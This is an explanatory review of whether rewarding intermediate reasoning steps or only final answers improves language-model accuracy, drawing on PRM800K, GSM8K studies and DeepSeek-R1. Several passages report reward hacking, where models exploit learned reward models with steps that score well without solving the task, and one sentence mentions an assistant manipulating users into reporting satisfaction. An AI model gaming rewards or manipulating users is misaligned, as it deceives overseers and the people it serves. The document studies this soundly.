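# When Rewarding Sound Intermediate Reasoning Improves Final Performance and When It Costs Performance

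## Rewarding the reasoning and rewarding the answer

Large language models solve many problems better when they write out intermediate steps before answering. In training, developers can reward the answer alone or also reward the reasoning that leads to it. The choice affects accuracy because it changes what a model learns from each attempt. It also affects safety because people who oversee a model want its written reasoning to be sound, as well as its conclusions. Researchers disagree about whether rewarding sound steps makes final answers better, worse or no different, partly because they compare dissimilar experiments.

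*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that lead to the final output. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The chain of thought works out that two cans hold six balls, then adds five before giving the answer, eleven. Showing the largest models eight worked examples of this kind more than doubled their success rate on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. There was almost no gain when a row of dots replaced the steps or when the steps came after the answer.

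That experiment involved no training. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model itself, by trial and score. The model attempts a problem, some procedure scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a common recipe. The model writes sixteen attempts at each question, and attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives an "advantage":

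$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Each advantage applies to every step in its attempt, good or bad. If every attempt fails, the scores are all equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

The rewards in that recipe are outcome rewards, which depend only on the final result. A process reward, or step reward, depends on the intermediate steps. *VeriGate* (2026) writes an outcome reward as one number $R_{\text{out}}(x, y)$ for the whole response $y$ to a problem $x$, and a process reward as $r_{\text{proc}}(x, y_{<t}, y_t)$, which scores the step $y_t$ given the problem and the steps before it.

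Developers call a reward verifiable when a program can check the result. DeepSeek's program compared the answer in a marked box with the known answer, or ran the model's code against test cases. Such a reward contains little noise, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that successes may be rare and that the method applies only where the output can be verified objectively. Reasoning steps written in ordinary prose can rarely be checked automatically in this way, so they need a step checker, which may be a person, a program, a proof assistant or another trained model.

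Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built both kinds of trained checker at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained an outcome reward model (ORM) on solutions labelled by final answer to predict whether a new solution is correct. They trained a process reward model (PRM) on labels for single steps to estimate the probability that each step is correct. The solution's score is the product of those probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.08. Unlike a verifiable reward, an ORM's score is a learned guess, which can be wrong but is useful when nobody has the answer key.

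### A right answer by a wrong step

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both 6s gets the correct answer, 1/4, through an invalid step. In his foreword to Ekhad (2017), *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations*, Doron Zeilberger retells the story of a lecturer who did this in front of a class of engineering students, and nobody objected for more than a minute and a half.

An outcome reward gives the solution full marks. A correct step checker gives it none, since its only substantive step is false. Reinforcement learning on this one problem with an outcome reward would therefore make digit-striking more probable, but training on a larger set of problems would make it less probable. Excluding those with zeros, 360 two-digit fractions below one have a numerator whose second digit matches the denominator's first, and the trick works on four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98.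 On the other 356 it gives a wrong answer and gets no reward. How much harm an outcome reward does thus depends on how often a bad method happens to give the right answer across the training problems.

A solution can also contain sound steps but end with the wrong answer. Suppose one divides 16 by 16 to get 1, divides 64 by 16 to get 4, and then wrongly gives 4 as the final answer. The outcome reward is zero, the same as for a nonsensical solution, and the update makes the sound divisions less probable along with the mistake. A step checker credits both divisions and locates the mistake in the last line. But if the training procedure adds up the credit for each step, this wrong solution can receive more reward than a short correct one.

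Language models do produce solutions like the 16/64 one. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which the model must work out how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly finds that he uses six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by two and gets the right answer, twelve. Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, measured how often this happens using what they called trace error, the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step.

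How many correct solutions a checker penalises depends on what it counts as a wrong step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step, but the argument for the answer failed in only two of these. In the other 22, the model had repaired the error or made it in an exploratory branch, a side remark or a calculation that the answer did not depend on. A strict checker would penalise all 24 solutions, while one that looked only for broken arguments would penalise two. Errors are also hard for human and model labellers to locate. When physicists and a panel of language models each named a first wrong step in the same solution, they named the same one only about half the time.

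### Selecting, reinforcing and imitating

"Process supervision beats outcome supervision" can describe three different experiments.

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to a problem and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This tests how well the reward model ranks a given set of solutions, without changing the model that wrote them. Lightman and colleagues ran only this experiment and left reinforcement learning to later work.

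Reinforcement learning trains the solution writer to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including any bad reasoning it overrates. Raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task is called reward hacking. DeepSeek's developers said they had observed it in large-scale training against learned reward models, and they used neither ORMs nor PRMs for reasoning tasks. Selection can also favor a bad solution, since with a large N the top-scoring one may have been overrated, but it doesn't train the solution writer to produce more like it.

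Imitation needs no reward. Developers train the model to reproduce worked solutions, usually written by people. Uesato and colleagues count this as process-based because the model learns from every line of the solution, not just the last.

Their study is useful because it ran all three on GSM8K with the same 70-billion-parameter base model.

| Comparison | Method | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
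|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation against outcome reward, majority vote | Imitating worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| | Reinforcement learning on final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Selection among solutions from the imitation-trained model | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation, then selection | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The PRM comes out slightly ahead in selection and slightly behind after reinforcement learning. Neither gap deserves much weight, since they amount to about nine and three problems on a test set of 1,319. The trace error figures are also uncertain, because they come from 200 solutions per method and the raters often disagreed. The gap in trace error between imitation and final-answer training is larger, but still quite noisy. The table shows only that an advantage in ranking finished solutions does not necessarily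 last when a model trains against the same kind of checker.

### Soundness and progress

A step reward can also pay for different properties of a step. A step is sound if it follows from what came before and from true premises. It makes progress if it raises the chance of reaching a correct answer. Write $V_t$ for the probability that the model will finish correctly after step $t$; the progress of that step is then

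$$V_t - V_{t-1}.$$

A reasoning step can be sound without making progress, such as one that restates the question. Lightman and colleagues ran into this problem while collecting their labels. Their labellers could mark a step negative, neutral or positive, where neutral meant correct and reasonable, and positive meant that the step also moved toward the solution. In an early phase, when labellers steered the solution one step at a time, many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that made almost no progress.

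The 16/64 example shows that a step can make progress without being sound. Suppose a model simplifies this fraction correctly 80% of the time when it starts from the bare question. Restating the question leaves the figure at 80%. Writing 16/64 = 8/32 is a sound step that might raise it to 90%, which is progress of 0.1. Striking out the sixes leaves only 1/4 to copy down, so the figure rises to nearly 100%. This last step is invalid but makes the most progress of the three, so it would earn the highest reward for progress and no reward for soundness.

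This matters in practice because progress is much easier to label. A program can have a model complete a half-finished solution many times and count how many completions reach the known answer, so no person has to read the steps. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such estimates take a lot of computation and can diverge from the steps' intrinsic correctness. An ORM can also provide step rewards without being trained on step labels. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs to predict, after every step, whether the solution would end in the right answer, which is an estimate of $V_t$.

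Conversely, Bista (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that a PRM may reward steps that look plausible individually but never lead to a solution.

### What counts as an alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance or cost that developers give up to make a system safer. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes the performance part as a difference between two scores on the same evaluation:

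$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the score, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after it. The tax is negative if the safer model scores higher. Experiments have found both positive and negative taxes. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested Anthropic's models on programming tasks with and without a long prompt that encouraged helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The small models did worse with the prompt and the two largest did better. DeepSeek's developers found a positive tax when they rewarded their model for keeping its chain of thought in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

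Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance from development cost and delay before release. Leike, who co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, also proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If the safer model must write two solutions and keep the better one to match a less safe model, the tax is 100%. A step reward can improve performance, which makes its performance tax negative, and still have a substantial development tax, since Lightman and colleagues needed about 800,000 human step labels.

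The natural comparison for step rewards is the same model trained or selected with outcome rewards. A gain or loss can be credited to the reward only if everything else is held equal, especially the base model and its earlier training. Uesato and colleagues used the same final-answer reward for reinforcement learning from two starting points. Trace error was 19.8% when training started from a model prompted with a few examples, and 12.1% when it started from a model that had imitated worked solutions.

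Data and labels are harder to match. Uesato and colleagues trained the ORM they used for selection on 96 sampled solutions to each training problem. They trained their PRM on 1,560 labelled solutions in total, starting from the ORM's parameters, so the test was closer to one of outcome labels plus some step labels than of step labels alone. Lightman and colleagues had a similar problem in their largest experiment, where they trained the ORM on roughly ten times as much data and the PRM on solutions they had picked for being convincing and wrong. They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they trained every reward model on the same solutions and varied only the labels. A fair comparison also matches computation, both in training and in the number of solutions each method may sample at test time.

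Measuring the alignment tax also requires measuring safety. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed safety target. A step reward that raises accuracy without making the reasoning sounder is a better training method, but it is not evidence about the tax. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported a negative alignment tax in mathematics based on best-of-N selection. A negative tax would remove a commercial reason to avoid the safer method.

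There are three views on that claim. Lightman and colleagues hold that checking each step raises final accuracy, because a model learns more from a label that locates an error than from one that only signals an error. Others hold that rewarding final answers is enough, since a model trained against a reliable check of its answers can find good reasoning without anyone grading the steps. A third view is that learned step rewards lower final accuracy, because during training the model finds steps that score well but don't solve the problem.

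## The view that checking each step raises final accuracy

The main evidence for this view is still the 2023 experiment by Lightman and colleagues, in which a process reward model (PRM) clearly beat an outcome reward model (ORM) at best-of-N selection. The test counted only correct final answers, which an ORM is trained to predict, so it should have favored the ORM. Later systems have reached much higher accuracy than the PRM did, but few studies since have compared step labels with final-answer labels as carefully.

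### The experiment behind PRM800K

The problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues used 12,000 of them for training and held back 500 randomly chosen problems for the test. A single model, the generator, wrote all the solutions. They had fine-tuned it from GPT-4 to put each step on its own line, and they never trained it with either reward.

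Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the team released the labels as a dataset called PRM800K. The labellers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, which might have tied them to one method. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of the screening questions.

In about 95% of the data, labellers stopped at the first wrong step, which makes step labels simple to compare with outcome labels. If a solution is entirely correct, both kinds of label give the same information, that every step is right. If it is wrong, the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. The two also take similar labour, because a person without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway to judge the whole solution.

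The PRM's top choice among 1,860 solutions per problem was right on 78.2% of the 500 test problems when neutral steps counted as correct. Scoring each solution by its lowest step score, rather than the product of its step scores, gave 77.6%, so the choice of rule mattered little. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report 72.4% for the ORM, or 29 fewer problems solved. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no reward model.

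The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. A larger pool is more likely to contain a rare correct solution, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model overrates. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the pool grew, while the PRM's did not. On a much harder problem, the generator simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° to −√3 only about once in a thousand attempts. A majority vote would almost certainly miss such a rare answer, but the PRM ranked a correct solution first.

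Some MATH problems had probably appeared in GPT-4's training data, so Lightman and colleagues also tested the reward models on Advanced Placement (AP) exams in calculus, chemistry and physics and on two American mathematics contests, all too recent for the generator to have seen. Choosing among 100 solutions per question, the PRM got 72.9% right, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The PRM led on every exam, though on the contests it beat the ORM by only three or four questions out of 84. The ORM did worse than majority voting in all three AP subjects.

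### Separating the labels from the data

The two large reward models were trained on different solutions, random ones for the ORM and mostly wrong ones for the PRM, so the 5.8-point gap reflects both the kind of label and the choice of solutions. Training the ORM on PRM800K would not have been a fair test either, because only about 14% of those solutions end correctly, and mixing in random solutions did not improve the ORM. The ORM was also at a disadvantage because its labels came from an automatic check of the final answer, which passes solutions like the 16/64 one.

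Lightman and colleagues addressed both problems in a second experiment with smaller models, which had used about 200 times less computation in pretraining. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large PRM served as the labeller. The team sampled up to 200 solutions per problem and trained reward models on identical solutions with three forms of supervision:

- **Step labels:** the large PRM labelled each step up to the first one it judged wrong.
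- **Whole-solution labels from the PRM:** a solution counted as correct only if the large PRM found no wrong step in it.
- **Whole-solution labels from the answer check:** a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right.

Step labels gave the best results at every size of training set. The PRM's whole-solution labels did better than the answer check, so false labels caused some of the ORM's disadvantage. That part of the disadvantage would shrink in a domain where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer. Lightman and colleagues suspect that MATH exaggerates the problem of false labels, and they regard the PRM's whole-solution labels as the fairer baseline. Step labels add only the location of the first error to that baseline, and they still beat it.

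This is the best evidence for the view, though using a PRM as the labeller may have favored step labels. If the PRM wrongly rejects the eighth step of a sound ten-step solution, the solution's only outcome label is wrong, but seven of its eight step labels are still right.

The small-scale setup also allowed a test of active learning, or choosing the most useful examples to label. The team trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. They then filled 80% of a new training set with the highest-scoring solutions that had wrong answers. These are informative because the small PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. The team estimated that this made labelling 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions. The estimate relies on labels from the large PRM, because repeating the test at full scale with human labels was too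 expensive. The method also relies on checking outcomes, since it needs an answer key to identify the wrong solutions.

### Why the location of an error helps

Lightman and colleagues explain the result in terms of credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of an attempt led to its success or failure. If a twenty-line solution has a mistake in line 12, their ORM is trained with the target "incorrect" for every word, including those in the eleven correct lines before the mistake. The ORM can learn what went wrong only by comparing many solutions that share some lines and differ in others. In the PRM's training data, the first eleven lines are marked correct and line 12 is marked wrong.

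The advantage should be greatest on hard problems. If the generator fails 99 times out of 100, an ORM can be right 99% of the time by always predicting failure, so it learns almost nothing from another failed attempt. With step labels, each failed attempt shows where a mistake occurred and often provides several examples of sound steps as well. In the main phase of data collection, only 13% of the solutions ended correctly, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct.

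A shortage of successful attempts can't fully explain the PRM's lead, which appeared at every level of difficulty, including the easiest problems, where the generator often succeeds. The number of labels also matters. In the small-scale experiment, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues use this result to explain why Uesato and colleagues, who used far fewer step labels, had found a near-tie.

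### Mathematics, selection and final answers

OpenAI announced that it had trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". Only the reward models learned from the labels, though the wording can suggest that the reward improved the generator. OpenAI also said it was unknown how far the results would generalize beyond mathematics.

Grading by final answer also does not measure the safety benefit. A chosen solution with a false step and a right answer counted as a success, and Lightman and colleagues did not report how many of the chosen solutions were sound. Their examples include mistakes that the PRM missed. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to have the same contents again. The PRM accepted the generator's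 count of five favorable outcomes out of thirty, but the right count is ten, because Bob has two balls of the color Alice gave him.

### What later work kept and revised

PRMs have often continued to outperform ORMs at selecting solutions to mathematics problems. In a comparison on MATH with three open models, included in the survey by Liu and colleagues, PRMs beat ORMs by 1.7 to 4.1 points when choosing among 256 solutions. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds when trained on PRM800K from the same base models, and the PRM again did better.

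*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2025), reports a less favorable result. The team trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to choose among eight solutions from a newer seven-billion-parameter model. It averaged 64.9% across seven tests, below the 66.2% of majority voting. A pool of eight leaves less to gain than a pool of 1,860. The generator was also much stronger, reaching 87.1% on MATH by majority vote, and its solutions may have differed from the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K.

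The team then built a better PRM from automatic labels. One set of labels came from completing each partial solution eight times, the other from a language model that judged the steps directly. The team kept only the solutions where both sets placed the first error at the same step, which was about 40% of solutions in a trial. The resulting PRM averaged 67.6%. A larger version averaged 69.3%, against 68.9% for an ORM of the same size, but the ORM scored higher on four of the seven tests.

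**Recovering from errors.** Stopping at the first error discounts everything after it, but newer models often notice and correct their mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that process reward models (PRMs) did particularly badly on solutions with a wrong step but a right answer, and that larger PRMs did worse on them than smaller ones. Long solutions are also a problem, because each extra step gives the PRM another chance to reject sound reasoning and lowers the product of the step scores. If fifty steps each score 0.98, the product is only 0.36. Lee and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions about a PRM's errors at each step, its expected squared error on a logarithmic scale grows at least in proportion to the number of steps.

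Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, revised the scoring rule to allow for repairs. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step $t$: $\alpha_t$, that the step breaks a valid argument, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs a broken one. The probability $p_t$ that the argument is valid after step $t$ is then

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

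Suppose an argument is certainly valid ($p = 1$) until a step with $\alpha = 0.9$ lowers $p$ to 0.1. If the next step has $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.8$, $p$ rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. If repair is impossible, every $\beta_t$ is zero, so the formula becomes a plain product like the one used in 2023, and $p$ stays at 0.1. Allowing repair raised selection accuracy slightly, from 73.6% to 74.4%.

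*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which trains a process reward model from outcome labels, still multiplies the step scores to score a solution. Zhang and colleagues found that multiplying works well when the step labels come from people or from a language model acting as judge. When the labels were based on completions, the last step's score worked better, because each step's score already estimates the chance of finishing correctly and multiplying these estimates makes little sense.

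**Checkers that reason.** The 2023 reward models gave a score without explanation. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM to write out its assessment of each step first. They had a language model write these assessments and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels in PRM800K. This took about 8,000 step labels, or 1% of the dataset. The new PRM equalled or beat a conventional one trained on all the labels at choosing among solutions to mathematics problems. It was also 8 points better on a physics test, though the test had only 86 questions. When the team filtered the assessments by final answer instead of by step labels, they kept almost twice as many but got a substantially worse PRM, so knowing where the errors were still helped a checker that could reason.

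However, an ORM can reason in the same way. When Lee and colleagues trained both kinds of model to write an assessment before giving a verdict, the ORM did slightly better even in mathematics. This weakens the argument from credit assignment, because a checker that can find the mistake itself may have less need for a label that points to it.

Lee and colleagues also compared the reward models on multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. The conventional PRM and ORM performed about equally, and the ORM that wrote assessments did best overall. A language model labeled the steps for these questions, whereas people labeled those for mathematics, so label quality changed along with the subject. Label quality alone can make a large difference. When the team flipped some of the PRM800K labels at random, the conventional PRM became much worse at recognizing correct solutions. Training on the subject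 itself can help. *Fin-PRM* (2025) describes a PRM for financial reasoning that beat majority voting by more than 5 points on financial questions. The other baselines were PRMs for mathematics, so we can't tell from this result whether step labels were better than outcome labels.

Recent studies also test whether a checker can locate the first wrong step in a solution. The error-finding score in the table combines how often the checker finds that step with how often it accepts a fully correct solution. The rows for Zhang and colleagues give averages for choosing among eight solutions, while those for Gan and colleagues give averages over pools of 8 to 128, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

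| Study | Reward model | Selection accuracy | Error-finding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | PRM, human step labels | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| | PRM, labels from completions | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| | Large ORM | 68.9% | 38.9 |
| | Large PRM, filtered labels | 69.3% | 78.3 |
| Gan and colleagues | Step labels only | 72.0% | 58.3 |
| | Outcome labels only | 74.2% | 56.2 |
| | Both | 74.4% | 65.8 |

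The large PRM and the large ORM have almost the same selection accuracy, but the PRM is far better at finding errors. In Gan and colleagues' study, adding step labels to outcome labels raised selection accuracy by only 0.2 points and the error-finding score by nearly 10. Their outcome labels were unusually clean because a language model had filtered them to reduce the number of correct answers reached through bad reasoning. They also used three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one, so the rows with a single kind of label reflect different amounts of data.

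Zhang and colleagues explain why a PRM can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Their generator often reached right answers through flawed steps, especially on harder problems. When only final answers count, a PRM that marks such solutions down may lose accuracy, while one that overlooks the flaws does not. Four of the open PRMs they examined gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. They concluded that tuning PRMs only for best-of-N selection makes them behave more like ORMs.

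## The view that rewarding final answers is enough

DeepSeek showed in 2025 that a model can reach high accuracy in mathematics and programming without anyone grading its steps. Some researchers argue that rewarding final answers also makes the reasoning sounder, because a model that reasons well gets more answers right. Evidence on soundness is harder to collect than evidence on accuracy, since a person or a program has to judge the reasoning.

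### Answers and worked solutions in grade-school mathematics

Uesato and colleagues started outcome training either from a base model prompted with five worked examples or from the same model after it had imitated the worked solutions to about 7,000 GSM8K problems. In each of five rounds of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, then learned to imitate those with the right final answer or, in a second variant, the one that an ORM scored highest. In a third variant, the model built its solutions step by step, and a PRM picked the best of 96 candidates for each step.

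Without a reward model, training on final answers gave an error rate only about one percentage point higher than imitating worked solutions. When an outcome reward model (ORM) chose among 96 solutions, the error rates were 16.6% for training on final answers and 14.8% for imitation. Training on final answers also required much less human writing, because a final answer takes one to four tokens (words or pieces of words), while a worked solution takes hundreds.

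Trace error varied more. In every row of this table, an ORM chose among 96 solutions.

| Starting point | Further training | Wrong final answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | Final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| | ORM scores | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | None | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| | Final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| | ORM scores | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Uesato and colleagues contrast the 12.4% trace error with the 3.8% they got from reinforcement learning with a PRM. They conclude that low trace error requires either step feedback or a reward model that emulates it. But the PRM run started from the model that had imitated worked solutions. Training that same model on final answers gave a trace error of 3.7%, so the imitation explains more of the contrast than the PRM does. The 12.4% is also very uncertain. It falls to 2.1% if an error counts only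 when both raters saw one, and rises to 22.8% if one rater is enough.

### What an outcome reward model learns

The drop from 12.4% to 5.5% required no step labels, because the ORM learned only from final answers. The only human solutions given to the model were the five in its prompt. Yet training on the ORM's scores produced sounder reasoning and more correct answers than training on the answers directly.

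Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason when they compared the ORM's predictions with human step labels. The predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels 77% of the time, although the ORM was trained on final-answer labels. Some of this difference is expected, because a score for the second step can't account for a mistake made in the fifth, but the result was similar for the last step alone. The team suspects that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally, and that an ORM therefore learns to check the steps.

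Rewarding final answers alone works only if bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues warned that mathematics may be unusual in this respect. In other fields, bad behavior can raise the outcome score, for example when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the near-tie in final answers to too few step labels. Uesato and colleagues had 9,856, roughly an eightieth of the number in PRM800K, and a weaker base model. The two teams also count data differently. Lightman and colleagues say process supervision matched outcome supervision with less data, while Uesato and colleagues say outcome supervision needed fewer labels. Both claims can be true because the step labels covered 1,560 solutions and the answer labels covered roughly 680,000, but a program produced all the answer labels from about 7,000 known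 answers, fewer than the 9,856 step labels.

This explanation concerns reward models only and leaves open whether more step labels would have helped in reinforcement learning.

### What DeepSeek achieved with outcome rewards

DeepSeek used outcome rewards on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, without worked solutions to imitate. The developers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They rewarded correct answers and the proper use of tags around the reasoning, but did not reward the reasoning itself.

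The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Over about 5.3 million sampled solutions, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. Its solutions also grew much longer. The model began to re-examine earlier steps and try other approaches, although the reward did not depend on either.

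DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The developers therefore added stages to DeepSeek-R1's training in which the model imitated readable solutions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, only slightly more than R1-Zero, so outcome rewards alone had already produced most of the mathematical ability.

Outcome rewards were not enough for every model. Two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, made no meaningful progress on AIME problems. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with outcome rewards reached 47.0%, while one of the same size that imitated 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1 reached 72.6%. Imitation, a process-based method, therefore worked better at this size, but the samples came from a larger model that had learned largely from outcome rewards.

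### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- **Defining a step.** It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- **Judging a step.** Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- **Reward hacking.** The developers considered it inevitable once a model trains against a PRM. Retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computation and complicates the training process.

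The developers also say that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search. Those uses also require well-defined and well-judged steps, so the first two reasons can't be decisive on their own. The developers' argument therefore depends mostly on reward hacking and its consequences, which other teams have since studied directly.

DeepSeek gave no figures for its PRM experiments and cautioned that its failures do not show that PRMs can't work. Its results show that large gains are possible without PRMs, but without a matched run that added step rewards, they don't show how much a good PRM would have added.

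A common older algorithm trains a second model to predict the eventual reward from a partial solution. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explains why DeepSeek's algorithm omits this model. One reason is that later steps in a long solution may revise or contradict earlier ones, so a partial solution is a poor guide to the result. Rewards for progress face the same difficulty because they rely on a similar prediction, the estimate $V_t$.

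DeepSeek's case for outcome rewards also depends on having a reliable way to check answers. For tasks that lack one, such as writing, DeepSeek used human labels and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps, because with longer training a model can learn to exploit a learned reward.

### Learning to check by learning to solve

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is PRM Necessary?* that outcome training also teaches a model to judge steps. They used ProcessBench, the error-finding test on which Zhang and colleagues had scored their PRMs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored 83.7. The best PRM in the comparison, Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter model, scored 78.3.

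This comparison does not isolate the effect of outcome rewards. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than any of the PRMs, and it was trained to imitate worked solutions as well as on rewards. Both reasoning models could also write out an analysis before giving a verdict, while the PRMs only gave scores. A 32-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 76.7, against 49.3 for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Much of the ability to judge steps can therefore come from imitation.

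Feng and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained a seven-billion-parameter base model by rewarding only its answers, and both its accuracy and its ProcessBench score rose. On GSM8K and MATH problems, the ProcessBench score rose sharply within the first 80 training steps, faster than accuracy. Some of this early gain could come from the base model learning to give its verdict in the requested form, but one would expect both measures to improve if solving and checking draw on the same skills.

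The team also found that models judge solutions better on problems they can solve themselves. DeepSeek-R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 69% when it couldn't. For the ordinary Qwen model, the figures were 73% and 31%. Problem difficulty may explain part of this gap, since hard problems are also harder to check.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether a PRM could improve the reasoning models' results by choosing among their solutions. With 64 solutions per problem, the 72-billion-parameter PRM tied with majority voting for both models on all three contests. When the models scored their own solutions, they gained one or two problems on some contests and none on others. These gains are too small to establish an advantage, since an AIME contest set has only thirty problems.

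The self-scoring was particularly unreliable on hard problems. On one, QwQ-32B accepted 55 of its 64 solutions, of which only two were right. On the same problem, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 39, of which ten were right. A model that judges steps well on average may still judge its own work poorly on the problems where it most needs checking.

### Finding new solutions or repeating old ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) challenged the claim that outcome rewards improve reasoning. It compared models before and after outcome training using Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K sampled solutions has the right answer. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with many attempts. This suggested that training makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, but also makes it lose some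 others.

Later studies qualify this account but do not refute it. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that outcome-trained models lost more solvable questions than they gained, even as their single-attempt accuracy improved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable as training continued.

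Pass@K counts a lucky answer as a success, so a base model could also catch up by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes this objection for problems with numerical answers and proposes counting a problem as solved only if a minimum share of attempts succeed. If two of 64 attempts are right, the problem counts as solved under Pass@64 but not under a threshold of 50%. This measure penalizes guessing without examining the reasoning.

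### Why outcome training might favor sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome training improves the reasoning itself and that Pass@K hides the improvement. They support this with a theorem about the training recipe DeepSeek used.

Let $p$ be the share of a model's chains of thought that are sound and complete. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that such a chain ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the same probability for a flawed chain. With a large number of attempts, the average advantages are

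$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

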